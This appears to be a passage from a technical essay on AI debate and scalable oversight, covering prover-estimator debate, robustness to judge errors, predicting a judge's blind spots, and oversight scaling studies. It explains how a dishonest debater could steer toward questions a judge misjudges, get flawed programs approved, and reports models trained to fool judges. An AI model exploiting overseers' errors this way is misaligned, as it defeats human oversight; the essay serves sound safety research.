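Wei Dai, who had also asked how anyone could measure ε, raised a more basic problem in a comment on Irving's proposal. He replaced the human with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that a particular program T stops, and μ is uniform over programs. If she can't prove it herself, she has to cite the oracle's answers about T or related programs. These are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can include them all in the set whose answers he changes. Dai asked whether Bob really chooses his set after seeing the question. Irving's reply covered only how to set ε, but in the frozen-copy version Bob does choose afterward, because the overseer takes the snapshot after posing the question.

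The objection seems right for the protocol as written. If μ draws programs as random strings of bits, a particular program 100 bits long turns up about once in 10³⁰ draws, so an allowance of 1% would cover about 10²⁸ questions that rare. The clinical trials example has the same problem with smaller numbers. A majority of 25 trials could protect Alice when there were only 1,000 questions in μ. With a million questions, Bob can rewrite 10,000 answers, so Alice would need 20,001 trials even if they all agreed before he changed any. In general, Alice can't win with an argument whose questions together make up less than ε of μ, and that includes almost any argument about a specific program, drug or experiment.

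This makes the protocol useless for such questions but not unsafe, since Bob would defeat true and false statements alike. An obvious change is to make him choose R before he sees the question, so that a single allowance has to cover every debate. An unlimited Bob could still use it on the judge's real errors. But he gains as much from defeating a true statement as a false one, so he would do better to choose the questions that decide the most debates. Some false statements would then get through, so the original guarantee would no longer hold.

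Some arguments survive errors in unknown places even when they concern a single rare question. Suppose an oracle multiplies numbers by 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 101, but gives a wrong answer for the number 5. Someone who doesn't know the multiplier can still find the right answer for 5 by picking a random number r, asking about r + 5 and r, and subtracting the second answer from the first. With r = 40, the oracle returns 12 for 45 and 78 for 40, and 12 − 78 gives 35 after adding 101, which is 7 × 5. This fails for only two of the 101 possible values of r, so repeating it a few times and taking the most common result is very reliable. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed this technique, called self-correction, around 1990. It defeats Bob because each question by itself is a random draw from μ, so he can't anticipate it.

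Self-correction works for multiplication because its rigid structure connects the answer for one number to the answers for all the others. Nobody knows of anything similar for human judgment. Rewording a question is the closest equivalent, but ten rewordings of a question about one experiment are still about that experiment. Bob could name them all, and a judge who misunderstands the experiment may get all ten wrong.

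### Arguments that don't hang on a few answers

Two papers from 2026 avoid Dai's objection by measuring fragility within the argument itself. Both deal with arguments whose conclusions still hold when some answers are wrong, though neither builds on Irving's protocol.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls a computation *ε-robust* if its result stays the same when any share ε of the oracle's answers change, counting only the questions the computation asks. A computation that asks 10,000 questions and is robust at 1% can withstand 100 wrong answers, however rare those questions are elsewhere. For such computations, one AI is enough. It commits cryptographically to a full record of questions and answers and proves that the record leads to its conclusion. The overseer then picks about 2/ε questions from the record at random (200 in this example) and asks the human to answer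 them. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are false, the 200 checks will all miss the false ones at most about 13% of the time, and repeating the procedure lowers that figure.

These checks can detect when the AI has misreported what the human would say, but not when the human is mistaken, so the computation must tolerate both kinds of error. A computation that is robust at 2% could tolerate, say, 1% false entries and 1% human errors. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote of several people, though a vote doesn't correct mistakes that most of them share. They leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough.

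*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also uses two debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob can then either win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to a few of those answers, or choose one of the smaller claims for the next round. Suppose Alice concludes that a majority of papers support a claim. If she says two thirds of them do and her conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking such a paper at random. If she says 50 out of 99 do, a single wrong answer would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

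They express this with the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Bob can compute it without knowing which of Alice's answers are false. If the sensitivity is at most ρ in each of d rounds, a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For three rounds with ρ = 4 and 99 smaller claims per round, that is one in 64. About 300 debates, each ending in one human verdict, would catch a false claim 99% of the time, while the full tree has 970,299 questions at the bottom. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask the human questions.

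The proof treats the human's verdicts as correct, but it also implies a limit on how much human error the method can tolerate. An honest Alice loses whenever the debate ends on a question that the judge gets wrong. If that happens in 0.2% of three-round debates with ρ = 4, a dishonest Alice still loses at least 1/64 − 0.2%, or about 1.4%. An overseer could tell the two apart by running several thousand debates and comparing the loss rates, instead of failing Alice the first time she lost. The same reasoning works as long as the judge's error rate on these final questions is below half of 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4, that limit is about 0.8% for three rounds, but about one in two million for ten.

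So deep arguments require an almost perfect judge, and the relevant error rate is again the one on induced questions. A dishonest Alice chooses how to break up her claim, so she can pick smaller claims that the judge tends to get wrong. The sensitivity limit stops her from relying on one such claim, but she can still rely on fifty that share the same flaw.

Many real arguments may not meet the limit. UK AISI's research fund, The Alignment Project, expects most practical computations to have at least one point where a single mistake ruins the whole result, such as the step that defines what the question means before anyone presents evidence. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a judge who has to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether the next model is scheming. If the judge gets that wrong, every safety assessment that cites the experiment may be invalid, however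 much other evidence it contains.

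## Does debate with probability estimates protect against human error?

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins by pointing to the half of the range that Alice has miscounted, so he must be able to count primes himself. If he can't, a false argument may survive even though the judge makes no mistakes and both debaters know the argument is flawed. *Prover-estimator debate* addresses this by letting Bob give probabilities instead of pointing to a half. It protects the judge against arguments whose flaws neither AI can find, but not against the judge's own mistakes.

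### A flaw that neither debater can find

Let x be the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. The Miller–Rabin test, a fast check for primes, shows that x is not prime but doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to find one. Suppose Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into four intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test, so they know that one of her four statements is false, but neither knows which one.

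Bob has to guess which interval to attack, and he is right one time in four. Alice then divides that interval into four, and Bob has to guess again. The search covers about 10³⁰⁰ numbers, so he has almost no chance of reaching the factor. The debate ends on a number that doesn't divide x, and Alice wins.

Bob could instead offer a proof that the Miller–Rabin test works. But Alice can reply that one step of his proof must be wrong and that she doesn't know which, just as he says about her intervals. In either argument, a judge who checks a single step will almost always find it correct. This is the *obfuscated arguments* problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that it also arose without deliberate cryptography when people debated physics problems in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

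One remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, but for many problems the argument would be far too long. In 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considered another remedy, in which Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. If she claims to know where they lie, he can expose her. This works only if Bob can invent a problem that he can answer and that Alice can't tell from the real one. He can't do this for some problems, such as the proof-of-work puzzles behind some cryptocurrencies. A reader also pointed out that the copy could say that she doesn't know.

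### Giving odds instead of pointing

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published prover-estimator debate in 2025. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun then found an error in its main theorem, and all six published a corrected version of *Avoiding Obfuscation* in July 2026. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A weighted coin then lands on "yes" with that probability. If it matches Alice's answer, she gets a small starting payment of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument and ρ is the sensitivity that the rules allow it.
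2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities settles the subclaims for the moment, and an agreed rule works out whether the main claim would then be true. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she said, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
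5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw. A fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, supplies the evidence that the judge looks at, so she can't change it to suit the path she took.

In each round Alice gains, and Bob loses,

ρ^(−k) · a · (v − p)

where p is Bob's earlier probability and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 otherwise. The number a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The number k counts down from d to 0, so the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 when the judge decides.

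Bob can now deal with the false claim that x is prime. He first says that x is certainly not prime. When Alice offers her four intervals, he says that exactly one of the statements is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. These odds agree with his first answer, so Alice gains nothing by comparing the two.

She then picks an interval that Bob has said has a 75% chance of containing no factor. If she says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, before the weighting for the round. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she said "too high". After the next split, Bob gives each smaller interval a 1 in 16 chance of containing the factor, and he can continue this way without knowing where the factor is.

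### Why Alice can't find Bob's mistakes

Alice can choose much messier subclaims than these, including ones that are hard in ways Bob can't describe. The proof that Bob still has a good strategy uses outcome indistinguishability, which means no test in a given class can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn from a predictor's probabilities. Here the predictor is Bob, and the tests are small computations that can run Alice's strategy.

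Alice's payoff is one of these tests, because it turns a set of subclaims, answers and probabilities into a number between −1 and 1. Suppose replacing Bob's draws with the true answers changes the average of every such test by less than δ. Alice's average gain in a round is then within δ of what it would be with the true answers. With the true answers, she could gain only by knowing whether Bob's earlier probability was too high or too low. That knowledge would give her a test that distinguishes his earlier draws from the true answers, so it also gains her less than δ. She can therefore gain at most about 2δ per round.

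We still need to show that such probabilities exist and aren't too complicated. Let Z be the set of possible outcomes, which for q subclaims has 2^q members, one for each combination of true and false. The proof adapts the earlier procedure for building an error predictor. It first gives every combination the same probability. While some test can still distinguish Bob's draws from the true answers by δ or more, it shifts each combination's probability in proportion to the test's value on that combination.

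This is a form of gradient descent, and a standard theorem shows that it stops after O(|Z|/δ²) steps. Each step updates |Z| probabilities, so a circuit of size O(|Z|²/δ²) can compute the final probabilities if it can run Alice's strategy at any gate. For four subclaims and δ = 0.01, that is about 2.6 million gates, ignoring constant factors.

Nobody can run the procedure, because each step compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which the debate is meant to find. The procedure proves only that a suitable Bob exists, so training has to produce him another way. UK AISI suspects that any general construction takes exponential time, and asks for natural assumptions that would allow a faster one.

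This gives one half of the main theorem, called *soundness*. For any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob of bounded size who holds her average payoff to at most

Pr[Alice's answer is right] / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η covers everything she can gain from Bob's errors over the whole debate. An Alice who always lies gets at most η, even if she breaks her claims into subclaims that nobody can answer.

### Why an honest Alice needs spare evidence

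Bob can also use the same odds to defeat a true argument. Suppose x is prime, and Alice honestly says that none of the four intervals contains a factor. Bob can insist that exactly one of her statements is false and give each a 75% chance of being true. He is then completely wrong about x but only 25 percentage points off on each interval. If he repeats this for five rounds, he is off by less than 0.1 percentage points when the judge decides, so he loses almost nothing.

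Honest arguments therefore have to withstand small errors in the odds. A step in an argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. This ρ is the same quantity as the sensitivity in Li and colleagues' protocol. In the paper's example, the conclusion that a drug works requires a majority of medical studies to support it, and two thirds do. If a random quarter of the favourable studies is overturned, each has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is again 4. If a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims to be true, ρ equals q.

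The 2025 version got this definition wrong. It considered each subclaim's chance of being wrong given the answers to the others, which leaves out errors that occur together. Suppose a conclusion needs three of four supporting facts, all of which are true. If each answer is independently wrong 1% of the time, two or more are wrong together only about 0.06% of the time. But if errors always come in pairs, each answer can still be wrong just 1% of the time while the conclusion fails 2% of the time. The corrected definition accounts for this and gives ρ = 2. This matters for human judges because their biases can make them wrong about several related questions at once.

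The other half of the theorem, *completeness*, covers an honest Alice. She must know the answers to all her subclaims, and her argument must be ρ-stable. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, then her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, against a Bob of any size.

To see why, suppose ρ is 2, d is 5, and Bob insists that a true claim is false. This deprives Alice of her starting payment of 1/64. To stay consistent in later rounds, Bob can at best halve his error each time, from 100% to 50% to 25% and so on, so it is still 1/32 when the judge decides. The stakes are then 1, so he loses 1/32, twice what he saved.

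*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol, says it is unresolved whether most questions have stable arguments. In the discussion below it, Barnes argued that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples, because it excludes any true argument in which every step has to be right. A proof that the Miller–Rabin test works is one such argument. The 2026 revision suggests that debaters could prove their mathematical subclaims in a proof checker and keep the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

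### What it costs

The theorem bounds Bob's size by O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), where n is the length of the question in bits. Consider an argument five levels deep in which each claim has four subclaims and needs three of them, so that q = 4, d = 5 and ρ = 2. An honest Alice earns at least 1/64, so η has to be well below that. Setting it to a tenth as much gives

4 × 2¹² × 5² / (0.1/64)² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹

times n, before hidden constants. For a question of 1,000 bits, that is a circuit with more than 10¹⁴ gates, any of which may have to run Alice.

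Even a Bob of this size gives only a weak guarantee. A second theorem describes where training should settle, with Alice committing to a strategy and Bob responding almost as well as he can. Alice then answers more than 50% of questions correctly (the general bound is 1 − 5ηρ^(d+1)). The theorem also requires honest arguments to be stable and answerable on all but 0.16% of questions. Raising the guarantee to 95% requires η to be ten times smaller, which requires a Bob 100 times larger.

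An argument of this shape ends in only 1,024 questions, so the debaters could write them all out. The protocol is meant for deeper arguments, but η has to shrink as ρ^(d+1) grows, so each extra level multiplies Bob's size by about ρ² and the length of the full argument by q. With ρ = 2 and q = 4, both factors are 4, and by this bound the protocol never takes less computation than writing everything out. It can take less only when ρ² is less than q, which requires conclusions to have a good deal of spare evidence. Each added subclaim also multiplies the bound by at least eight.

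Li and colleagues avoid most of this burden for the same class of arguments, because their Bob only picks subclaims at random and doesn't have to imitate the truth. With ρ = 2 and d = 5, a false claim loses at least one debate in 32. In their protocol, honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over many questions, and only against a Bob who has adapted to Alice.

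The one attempt to train a prover and an estimator failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) had Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debate questions about long passages of text, with other language models as judges. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The judge's verdicts were also noisy, so rewards were only weakly related to correctness. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training. Their evidence fits at least as well with the models being too small, especially since the estimator was often close to 50% even with the passage in front of it. They didn't test obfuscated arguments.

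### What happens when the judge is wrong?

All these theorems treat H(x), what the judge says, as if it were f(x), what the judge ought to say. The judge in the earlier example believes that 91 is prime. If Bob gives this a 1% chance of being true, Alice says "too low", the judge agrees with her, and Bob loses 0.99. He does better to say 99%. Training therefore teaches Bob to predict what the judge will say, even when the judge is wrong. Outcome indistinguishability prevents Alice from finding Bob's errors, but it doesn't prevent her from finding the judge's.

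The theorems don't cover a judge who can be wrong, but their proofs allow some inferences. Suppose the judge gets each final question wrong independently with probability at most ε. If people answered all the final questions in a ρ-stable argument, the error rate could grow by a factor of at most ρ per level, reaching at most ρ^d·ε after d levels. With ρ = 2 and d = 5, a judge who errs 1% of the time could get the conclusion wrong up to 32% of the time. That limit allows for errors that cluster in the most damaging way. With independent errors, as assumed here, if each claim has four true subclaims and needs only three of them, the 1% error rate falls to 0.06% after one level and to almost zero after two.

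An actual debate puts only one of these questions to the judge, so the other answers can't correct a slip. Slips at a rate of ε change Alice's average payoff by at most ε. An honest Alice may earn only 1/64, or about 0.016, so slips at a rate of 1% could take away most of it. Carrying ε through the proof of the second theorem adds 2ρ^(d+1)·ε to the share of answers that may be wrong. In this example, that is 13 percentage points for ε = 0.1%, and for ε = 1% the guarantee disappears. The overseer can reduce independent slips by asking several people, which is practical because each debate ends in a single question.

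Fixed errors are worse than random ones. If the judge always gets the same 1% of questions wrong, the chance of a wrong verdict on each of those questions is 100%, so ρ-stability gives no useful limit on the change in Alice's payoff. That change depends on how many debates end on a misjudged question. Alice picks the subclaim in every round, so she can steer towards those questions, which she couldn't do if the errors were random.

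Spare evidence lets an honest argument survive some fixed errors. In the example with 1,024 final questions, it takes at least 32 wrong verdicts to overturn the main claim. But every wrong verdict makes the argument more fragile. If the judge is wrong about one of four supporting facts, reversing any of the other three overturns the conclusion, so ρ for that step rises from 2 to 3. A dishonest Alice can also build her whole argument from subclaims that the judge wrongly accepts. If the same bias leads the judge to accept them all, the argument can look as stable as a sound one.

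Some human errors also contradict one another. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, Charlie Steiner imagined people who rate any claim with a negative tone as improbable. Such a judge might accept "every patient stayed well" and reject "no patient was harmed". Suppose Bob predicts this and gives the first statement 100%, and Alice then offers the second as its only support. Bob fails the consistency check if he gives the second statement 0%, and the judge overrules him in the last round if he gives it 100%. The theorems assume that the correct answer to a claim follows from the correct answers to its subclaims, which isn't true of this judge's answers. Irving replied that systematic bias can make the full computation unsafe before any debate begins.

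### Could the estimator predict the judge's errors too?

To protect the judge, Bob would have to block questions that exploit systematic bias, perhaps under a rule like Irving's that lets him overrule some verdicts. The 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation* leaves this problem to future work.

Such a Bob would have to predict both the judge's verdict on a question and the probability p(x) that the verdict is wrong. Every debate already tests the first prediction, but no payoff in the protocol depends on the second. After Bob has committed to his predictions, an overseer could select some debates at random, send their final questions to a slower and more reliable panel, and reward Bob for predicting where the panel disagrees with the judge. But if the panel shares the judge's bias, Bob will learn to overlook it too.

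His error predictions would also have to be accurate on the questions that Alice steers towards. We can infer from the gradient-descent lemma that this is possible in principle, because the lemma holds for any pattern of outcomes. For any fixed Alice, there is a p of size O(1/δ²) whose predictions she can't distinguish from the judge's real errors. But constructing this p requires knowing the errors, and it may fail once Alice has had more training.

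Bob also needs a reason not to raise false alarms, because he gains by blocking any question that would go against him. Suppose the rules let him reverse the verdict on each final question with probability at most β. An honest argument then fails with probability at most ρ^d·β. If ρ = 2 and d = 5, keeping that below 10% limits β to about 0.3%, which is far too little to correct a question that the judge gets wrong half the time. Bob would need to know fairly precisely where the judge goes wrong, so that he could cast much stronger doubt on those few questions and almost none on the rest.

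## How does the protection weaken as AI becomes more capable?

A larger AI can run every test that a smaller one can, so as the class C grows, the share of a judge's errors that an AI can locate stays the same or rises, unless someone improves the judge. Theory limits the number of sharp rises but doesn't predict when they will happen.

### How many sharp losses are possible?

Let V(s) be the lowest mean squared error, E[(e − p)²], that any predictor p of size s can achieve when predicting the judge's errors e. Suppose a more capable AI can run the best earlier predictor p alongside a new test c. A *jump* occurs when c reveals a gap of more than α between e and p. Correcting p on the questions that c picks out then lowers the squared error by more than α², as in the procedure for building a multiaccurate predictor. The larger AI could use the corrected predictor, so V falls by more than α²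 at every jump.

The earlier limit on corrections therefore also applies to jumps, so there can be at most ε(1 − ε)/α² of them. For a judge who is wrong 5% of the time, V starts at 0.0475, which allows at most 475 jumps at α = 0.01 and 19 at α = 0.05. The limit of 19 is very loose. If p is 5% everywhere, even a test that picks out exactly the errors finds a gap of only 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which is below 0.05.

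The fraction of V that an AI has eliminated is a more informative measure. When an AI learns to recognise a group that makes up a share τ of the questions, and the error rate in that group differs from the prediction by d, V falls by τd². In the example of a million programs, telling apart concurrent programs, time-zone programs and the rest lowers V from 0.0475 to 0.0388, a fall of 18%. The remaining 82% comes from errors that look random to that AI.

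A serious loss of protection can also be too small to count as a jump. Suppose 9,000 of the judge's 18,000 errors on ordinary programs come from 10,000 programs that use an obscure library. An AI that learns to recognise the library raises its success rate on ordinary programs from 2% to 90%, but the gap is 0.01 × 0.88 = 0.0088, below a tolerance of 0.01.

The limit also doesn't restrict when the jumps happen, so they could come one per decade or all in the same week. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) connects this to the earlier result that links neural network training to multicalibration. The link fails at a limited number of "unlucky" network sizes, where a larger network would do much better, and the result doesn't identify those sizes.

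### Gradual decline or sudden collapse

Two hypothetical judges each wrongly approve 50,000 of a million flawed programs. One has ten blind spots of 10,000 programs each and approves half the programs in every one. The other's errors follow a rule that works like a cipher. Suppose each new generation of AI learns to recognise one more blind spot, and the tenth generation also breaks the cipher. The table shows what share of the errors the AI can locate and how many approvals it gets from submitting 1,000 flawed programs.

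| Generation | Ten blind spots: errors located | Approvals | Cipher: errors located | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 0% | 50 | 0% | 50 |
| 1 | 10% | 500 | 0% | 50 |
| 5 | 50% | 500 | 0% | 50 |
| 9 | 90% | 500 | 0% | 50 |
| 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% | 1,000 |

The limit on jumps allows both patterns because the collapse is a single jump and each blind spot is too small to count at α = 0.01.

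With the ten blind spots, the share of errors the AI can locate rises gradually, but most of the protection is lost once it finds the first blind spot. An AI that needs only a few hundred approvals has no use for the other nine until an overseer repairs the first. The gradual rise still warns the overseer, because each new generation of AI finds something, whereas with the cipher the overseer sees nine generations of reassuring results before the protection collapses.

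The cipher in this example is a *pseudorandom function*. It combines a question with a secret key and produces a number that looks random to anyone who doesn't have the key and can't break the function. The judge errs whenever that number falls in the lowest 5% of its range. A 60-bit key has about 10¹⁸ possible values, and a few hundred recorded verdicts are enough to recognise the right one. An AI that can try 10¹⁵ keys has about a 0.1% chance of finding it, while one that can try a thousand times as many will probably succeed.

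Strictly speaking, C has always contained a fairly small circuit that locates all of these errors, because it has the right key built in. The definition of C includes that circuit even if no one can find it. The protection collapses because the search for such a circuit improves, not because the circuits get larger.

An increase in the AI's size alone can also make the protection collapse. Dwork and Tankala describe an example by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan that needs no unproved assumption. For any size s, a polynomial with random coefficients and a degree that grows with s labels each question 0 or 1. There are far fewer circuits of size s than ways to choose the coefficients, so with high probability every circuit of size s has a correlation of at most 1/10 with the labels. But a circuit about n times larger, where n is the length of a question in bits, computes every label exactly.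 For questions of 1,000 bits, an AI could therefore go from a correlation of at most 1/10 to computing every label when its size grows by a factor of a few thousand.

Human errors don't follow random polynomials, but an AI could still quickly become able to locate them, because locating an error requires both predicting the judge's verdict and finding the correct answer. In the earlier example of a judge who is wrong on 40 questions out of 1,000, the AI made 30 mistakes at each task on the other questions. The table shows what happens when that number, m, changes.

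| Mistakes of each kind (m) | Questions flagged | Judge's error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 240 | 17% |
| 30 | 100 | 40% |
| 10 | 60 | 67% |
| 3 | 46 | 87% |
| 1 | 42 | 95% |

An AI that is about 90% accurate both at predicting the judge and at doing the work itself is wrong about most of the questions it flags as judge errors. At 99% accuracy, it is right about two thirds of the questions it flags. An AI could also learn to predict the judge years before it can do the work itself, and gain little from those predictions until then.

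### What can an overseer with weaker tools rely on?

The general result behind the multiaccurate predictors described earlier is the *complexity-theoretic regularity lemma*, which Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in 2009. For any error function, some predictor of size O(s/α²) passes every test of size s. In Dwork and Tankala's version, building the predictor takes fewer than 2/α² tests.

The predictor is therefore larger than the tests it passes, and the polynomial example shows why this is hard to avoid. A predictor of size s can't match the polynomial's labels, but a test about n times larger can compute them and detect the predictor's errors. Dwork and Tankala also cite a result by Chen, Chung and Liao (2018) that a predictor that can only run the tests, without looking inside them, must do so on the order of 1/α² times, which is 10,000 at α = 0.01. An overseer may therefore need a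 model of the judge much larger than the AI. The hardcore lemma involves a similar loss in size, and the estimator in prover-estimator debate has to be larger than the prover.

Supersimulators, the predictors described earlier that withstand tests much larger than themselves, seem to contradict this. Dwork and Tankala's exact statement explains why they don't. For every error function on n-bit questions, every whole number k and every tolerance α, there is some size s between n and

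n^(k^O(1/α²))

and a predictor of size at most s that no test of size up to s^k can distinguish from the real errors with an advantage above α. The overseer can't choose s, because it depends on the judge. In the polynomial example, by contrast, s comes first and the judge's errors are then designed to defeat predictors of that size. Those same errors pose no difficulty for a predictor large enough to contain the polynomial.

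The proof uses the same idea as the limit on jumps. It starts with a small predictor and searches all tests up to the k-th power of the predictor's size. If one of them exposes a gap, the proof adds that test to the predictor. This makes the predictor larger, so the next round searches a larger class of tests. Every round that finds a gap uses up some of the squared error, so eventually a round must find none.

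This process can take too long to be practical. If an overseer wants a predictor that withstands tests of up to the square of its own size, each round can double the exponent in the predictor's size. At α = 0.01 there can be up to 475 rounds, enough to multiply the exponent by a number with 143 digits. Even if the tests need only be ten times larger than the predictor, its size can grow by a factor of more than 10⁴⁷⁵, which far exceeds the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

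So for any judge, there are sizes at which a much larger AI would gain little over the overseer's model. But an overseer can't tell whether today's AI is one of those sizes, because checking would require a search through tests too large for the overseer's tools. In the example of the obscure library, an overseer whose tools can't recognise the library would expect about 20 approvals for every 1,000 ordinary programs submitted, but the AI could get 900.

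An overseer can still learn from past generations by using each new AI to search old verdicts and measuring how much it improves on the previous error predictor. If each of the last five generations lowered V by about 2% of its starting value, being one generation behind probably lowers it by about the same amount, provided the decline stays gradual. An overseer with early access to the newest model can shorten the lag by running this search before the model influences any verdicts, but a model the overseer doesn't trust may not report what it finds. Neither method gives any warning of a sudden collapse, as when a cipher is broken.

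### What does "bounded" rest on?

A limit on computing power has to include everything the AI can use. A language model that can't multiply two 300-digit numbers unaided can do it with one line of code, so the computer's capacity counts towards s if the model can run programs. A large quantum computer would let an AI factor N and undo the cubing in the cube-root example. Outside information about the judge, such as sleep records, counts too.

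New algorithms work differently because they enlarge the set of tests an AI can find without adding anything to C. Mathematics fixes which functions circuits of size s can compute. A new algorithm shows that a function was already in C, and that an overseer was wrong to believe certain errors were hidden.

AI now produces faster algorithms itself. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists results by an unreleased OpenAI model, including a faster method for the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The new method takes about 2^(0.49n) steps, compared with about 2^(0.5n) for the standard method since the 1970s. This halves the work for 100 numbers, but with the same computing power an AI can handle lists only about 2% longer, so the protection weakens gradually.

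Other results disprove an assumption outright. *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (Science Official, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis held that a basic logic problem, satisfying many three-part conditions at once, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Theorists had relied on it to argue that nobody can find k-cliques in a network much faster than current methods do. Dwork and colleagues' lower bound for predictors that withstand queries rests on a similar assumption about counting k-cliques. The disproof removes a main reason for thinking that no faster way to count them exists, though it doesn't supply one.

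In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best outcome under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps it takes doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. This probably exposes few human errors, since older methods already solved very large linear programs. The same release included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) discusses both results. Researchers had disagreed about whether the conjecture was true (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*), so expert opinion about what is hard is a weak foundation for a safety guarantee.

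Some beliefs about hardness do become theorems. In December 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported two proofs of the VP versus VNP conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P differs from NP. But such results concern a problem's hardest cases, while an overseer needs errors to be hard to locate on the questions that judges actually face.

The overseer can also benefit when a hardness assumption fails. If cubing were easy to undo, the overseer could recover the hidden number and check it, so an AI could no longer use cubing to build questions whose errors nobody else can recognise. The danger is greatest when only the AI has the algorithm for undoing cubing.

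### How does oversight fare as the gap widens?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI trying to defeat it. They gave every model an Elo rating in each role, as chess players have, and compared these with its general ability, for which they used ratings from the website Chatbot Arena. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is A, the overseer wins with probability

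1 / (1 + 10^((A − G)/400))

so a player 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, then level off once play is nearly perfect. The table gives their estimates for an overseer whose general rating is 400 points below the AI's.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate | Who gains more from general ability |
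|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a secret killer | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | AI |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% | Overseer |

A judge would score 50% by tossing a coin, so the figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks. In Backdoor Code, stronger models produced more working backdoors, but these fooled auditors no more often than weaker models' working backdoors did, which makes the result less alarming.

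These estimates assume that a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and that every step must succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in some game against an AI of equal general ability, and that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Overseeing an AI 800 points more capable then succeeds 9% of the time in one step, 25% in two, 33% in four and 27% in eight. The rate falls at eight because the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier steps. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, adding steps always lowers the success rate.

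Engels and colleagues told their models to act as adversaries rather than training them to do so. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to win a judge's approval for their answers to school mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues (2026) had written that such exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", where the policy is the model in training. Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the model they judged, yet it still learned to fool them. The table shows results for a model with half a billion parameters. Accuracy at ranking is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

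| Judge | Size relative to the model | Accuracy at ranking | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 3.1 times | 74% | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6.3 times | 84% | 27% | 86% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 14.9 times | 83% | 27% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 16.4 times | 84% | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 15.5 times | 89% | 16% | 47% |

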